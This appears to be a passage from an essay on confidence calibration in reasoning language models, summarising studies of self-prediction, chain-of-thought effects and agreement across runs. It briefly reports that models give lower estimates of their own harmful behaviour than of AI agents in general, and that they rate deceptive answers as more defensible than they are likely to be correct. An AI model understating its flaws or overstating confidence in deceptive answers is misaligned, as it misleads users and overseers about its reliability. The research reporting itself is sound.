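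That may not be self-knowledge, though. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35. The models seemed to know how AI assistants tend to behave, but little about themselves in particular. They also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

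These correlations concern rates across types of situation, so a model could do badly on them and still correctly identify an economics problem on which its answer could go either way. Together, the results suggest that one run can sometimes usefully predict the answers of others, but it would be unwise to rely on that prediction without checking it against real samples.

### What reasoning does to confidence

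Stated confidence should depend on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model states before reasoning, which estimates whether it will solve the problem, from the confidence it states afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right. By probability theory, the average of the later figures over many runs should equal the earlier one. If a model states 70% before reasoning, and seven runs in ten end at 90%, the other three should average about 23%.

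Following the end-of-chain view's advice can make a model overconfident here. A and B can't both be right, so at most 70 of the 100 runs are. If every run reports 90% because its own argument looked good, the runs are overconfident by at least 20 percentage points on average, whichever answer is true. Even if each run reported its reasoning faithfully, a user who trusted the 90% figure would be too confident in the answer.

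The evidence on whether reasoning makes models overconfident is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 settings. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites one study in which chains of thought raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, and another in which reasoning models became more overconfident the longer they reasoned. These results could all be true if reasoning models start out better calibrated but lose some of that calibration when they reason for too long.

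The probability a model gives its answer's tokens is a worse guide to whether the answer is right when the model reasons first. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. In one case a model measured something as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. The probability it gave to "3" rose as its chain of thought converged on that figure, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. By then the probability mostly reflected how well the answer matched what the model had just written. Agreement among ten separate runs remained a good guide to which answers were right.

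A chain of thought may determine a model's top answer without determining how much probability the model gives the alternatives. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each of seven reasoning models the chains that the others had written, on questions where 100 people had given differing answers. On one set of questions, the choice of chain explained over 99% of the differences in accuracy, but only 9% of the differences in how well the probabilities matched the spread of people's answers. The model reading the chain explained 83% of the latter. Most of the chain's effect on the top answer came at the very end, where it usually states a conclusion, so the first result may be little more than copying. The second gives some support to the prior-disposition view, since the uncertainty remaining in a run seems to come largely from the weights.

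Reasoning can help a model keep track of how much evidence it has. If a coin lands heads once in two tosses, or 20 times in 40, the best estimate for the next toss is 50% either way. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60% but the second only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) measured how many new tosses it took to shift the estimates of nine open models. An ideal reasoner would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses when they saw the full record, and 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was 58 to 67 in both cases. The estimate followed the written count even when the model had miscounted, so a counting error in the chain of thought can distort the confidence the model reports.

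What the user asks also matters. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. On deceptive answers, models often rated their defence well above the answer's chance of being correct. An honest run could show a smaller gap of the same kind after a page of arguments for B, so a user who wants to know whether B is right should ask how likely it is to be correct. Readers can't easily correct for this gap. When shown two deceptive answers, people preferred to follow the one with the higher defence rating in 78% of comparisons.

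### Reporting agreement between runs

A developer can run the model several times and tell the user how many runs gave the same answer, instead of relying on the confidence stated in a single run. The main drawback is the extra computation. Each run generates a full chain of thought, so ten runs use about ten times the computation of one, although the user needn't wait ten times as long if the runs happen in parallel.

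*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how extra runs affect confidence estimates, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. The combined signal is the average of the share of runs that agree and the confidence those runs state.

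| Signal | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining the model's stated confidence with the agreement between runs worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. The two signals must therefore carry partly different information, which counts against the view that one is the model's real confidence and the other only a noisy copy of it.

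Two runs are still too few to show how the answers split. On the 70/30 question, both runs would answer B 9% of the time, and the user would then read that the runs agreed on what is actually the less common answer. With five runs, B would be the majority answer 16% of the time.

More runs don't help when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting removed about the same fraction of the remaining errors on those problems with reasoning on or off. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its runs are less likely to disagree, which makes the error harder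 to detect by comparing them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with two other confidence signals on hard science and mathematics questions, and found that none was reliable enough by itself to decide when a model should decline to answer.

The wording of the report determines which view it presupposes. "Seven of ten runs answered A" is a count, which is compatible with all four views. "I'm 70% sure of A" turns the count into a credence, as the distribution view does, and attributes it to a speaker, although possibly none of the ten runs was 70% sure of anything. On the end-of-chain view, the software is reporting a vote, like the chair of a panel. It could also include the count in the prompt for an eleventh run, which could weigh the other runs' disagreement against its own reasoning before saying how sure it is.
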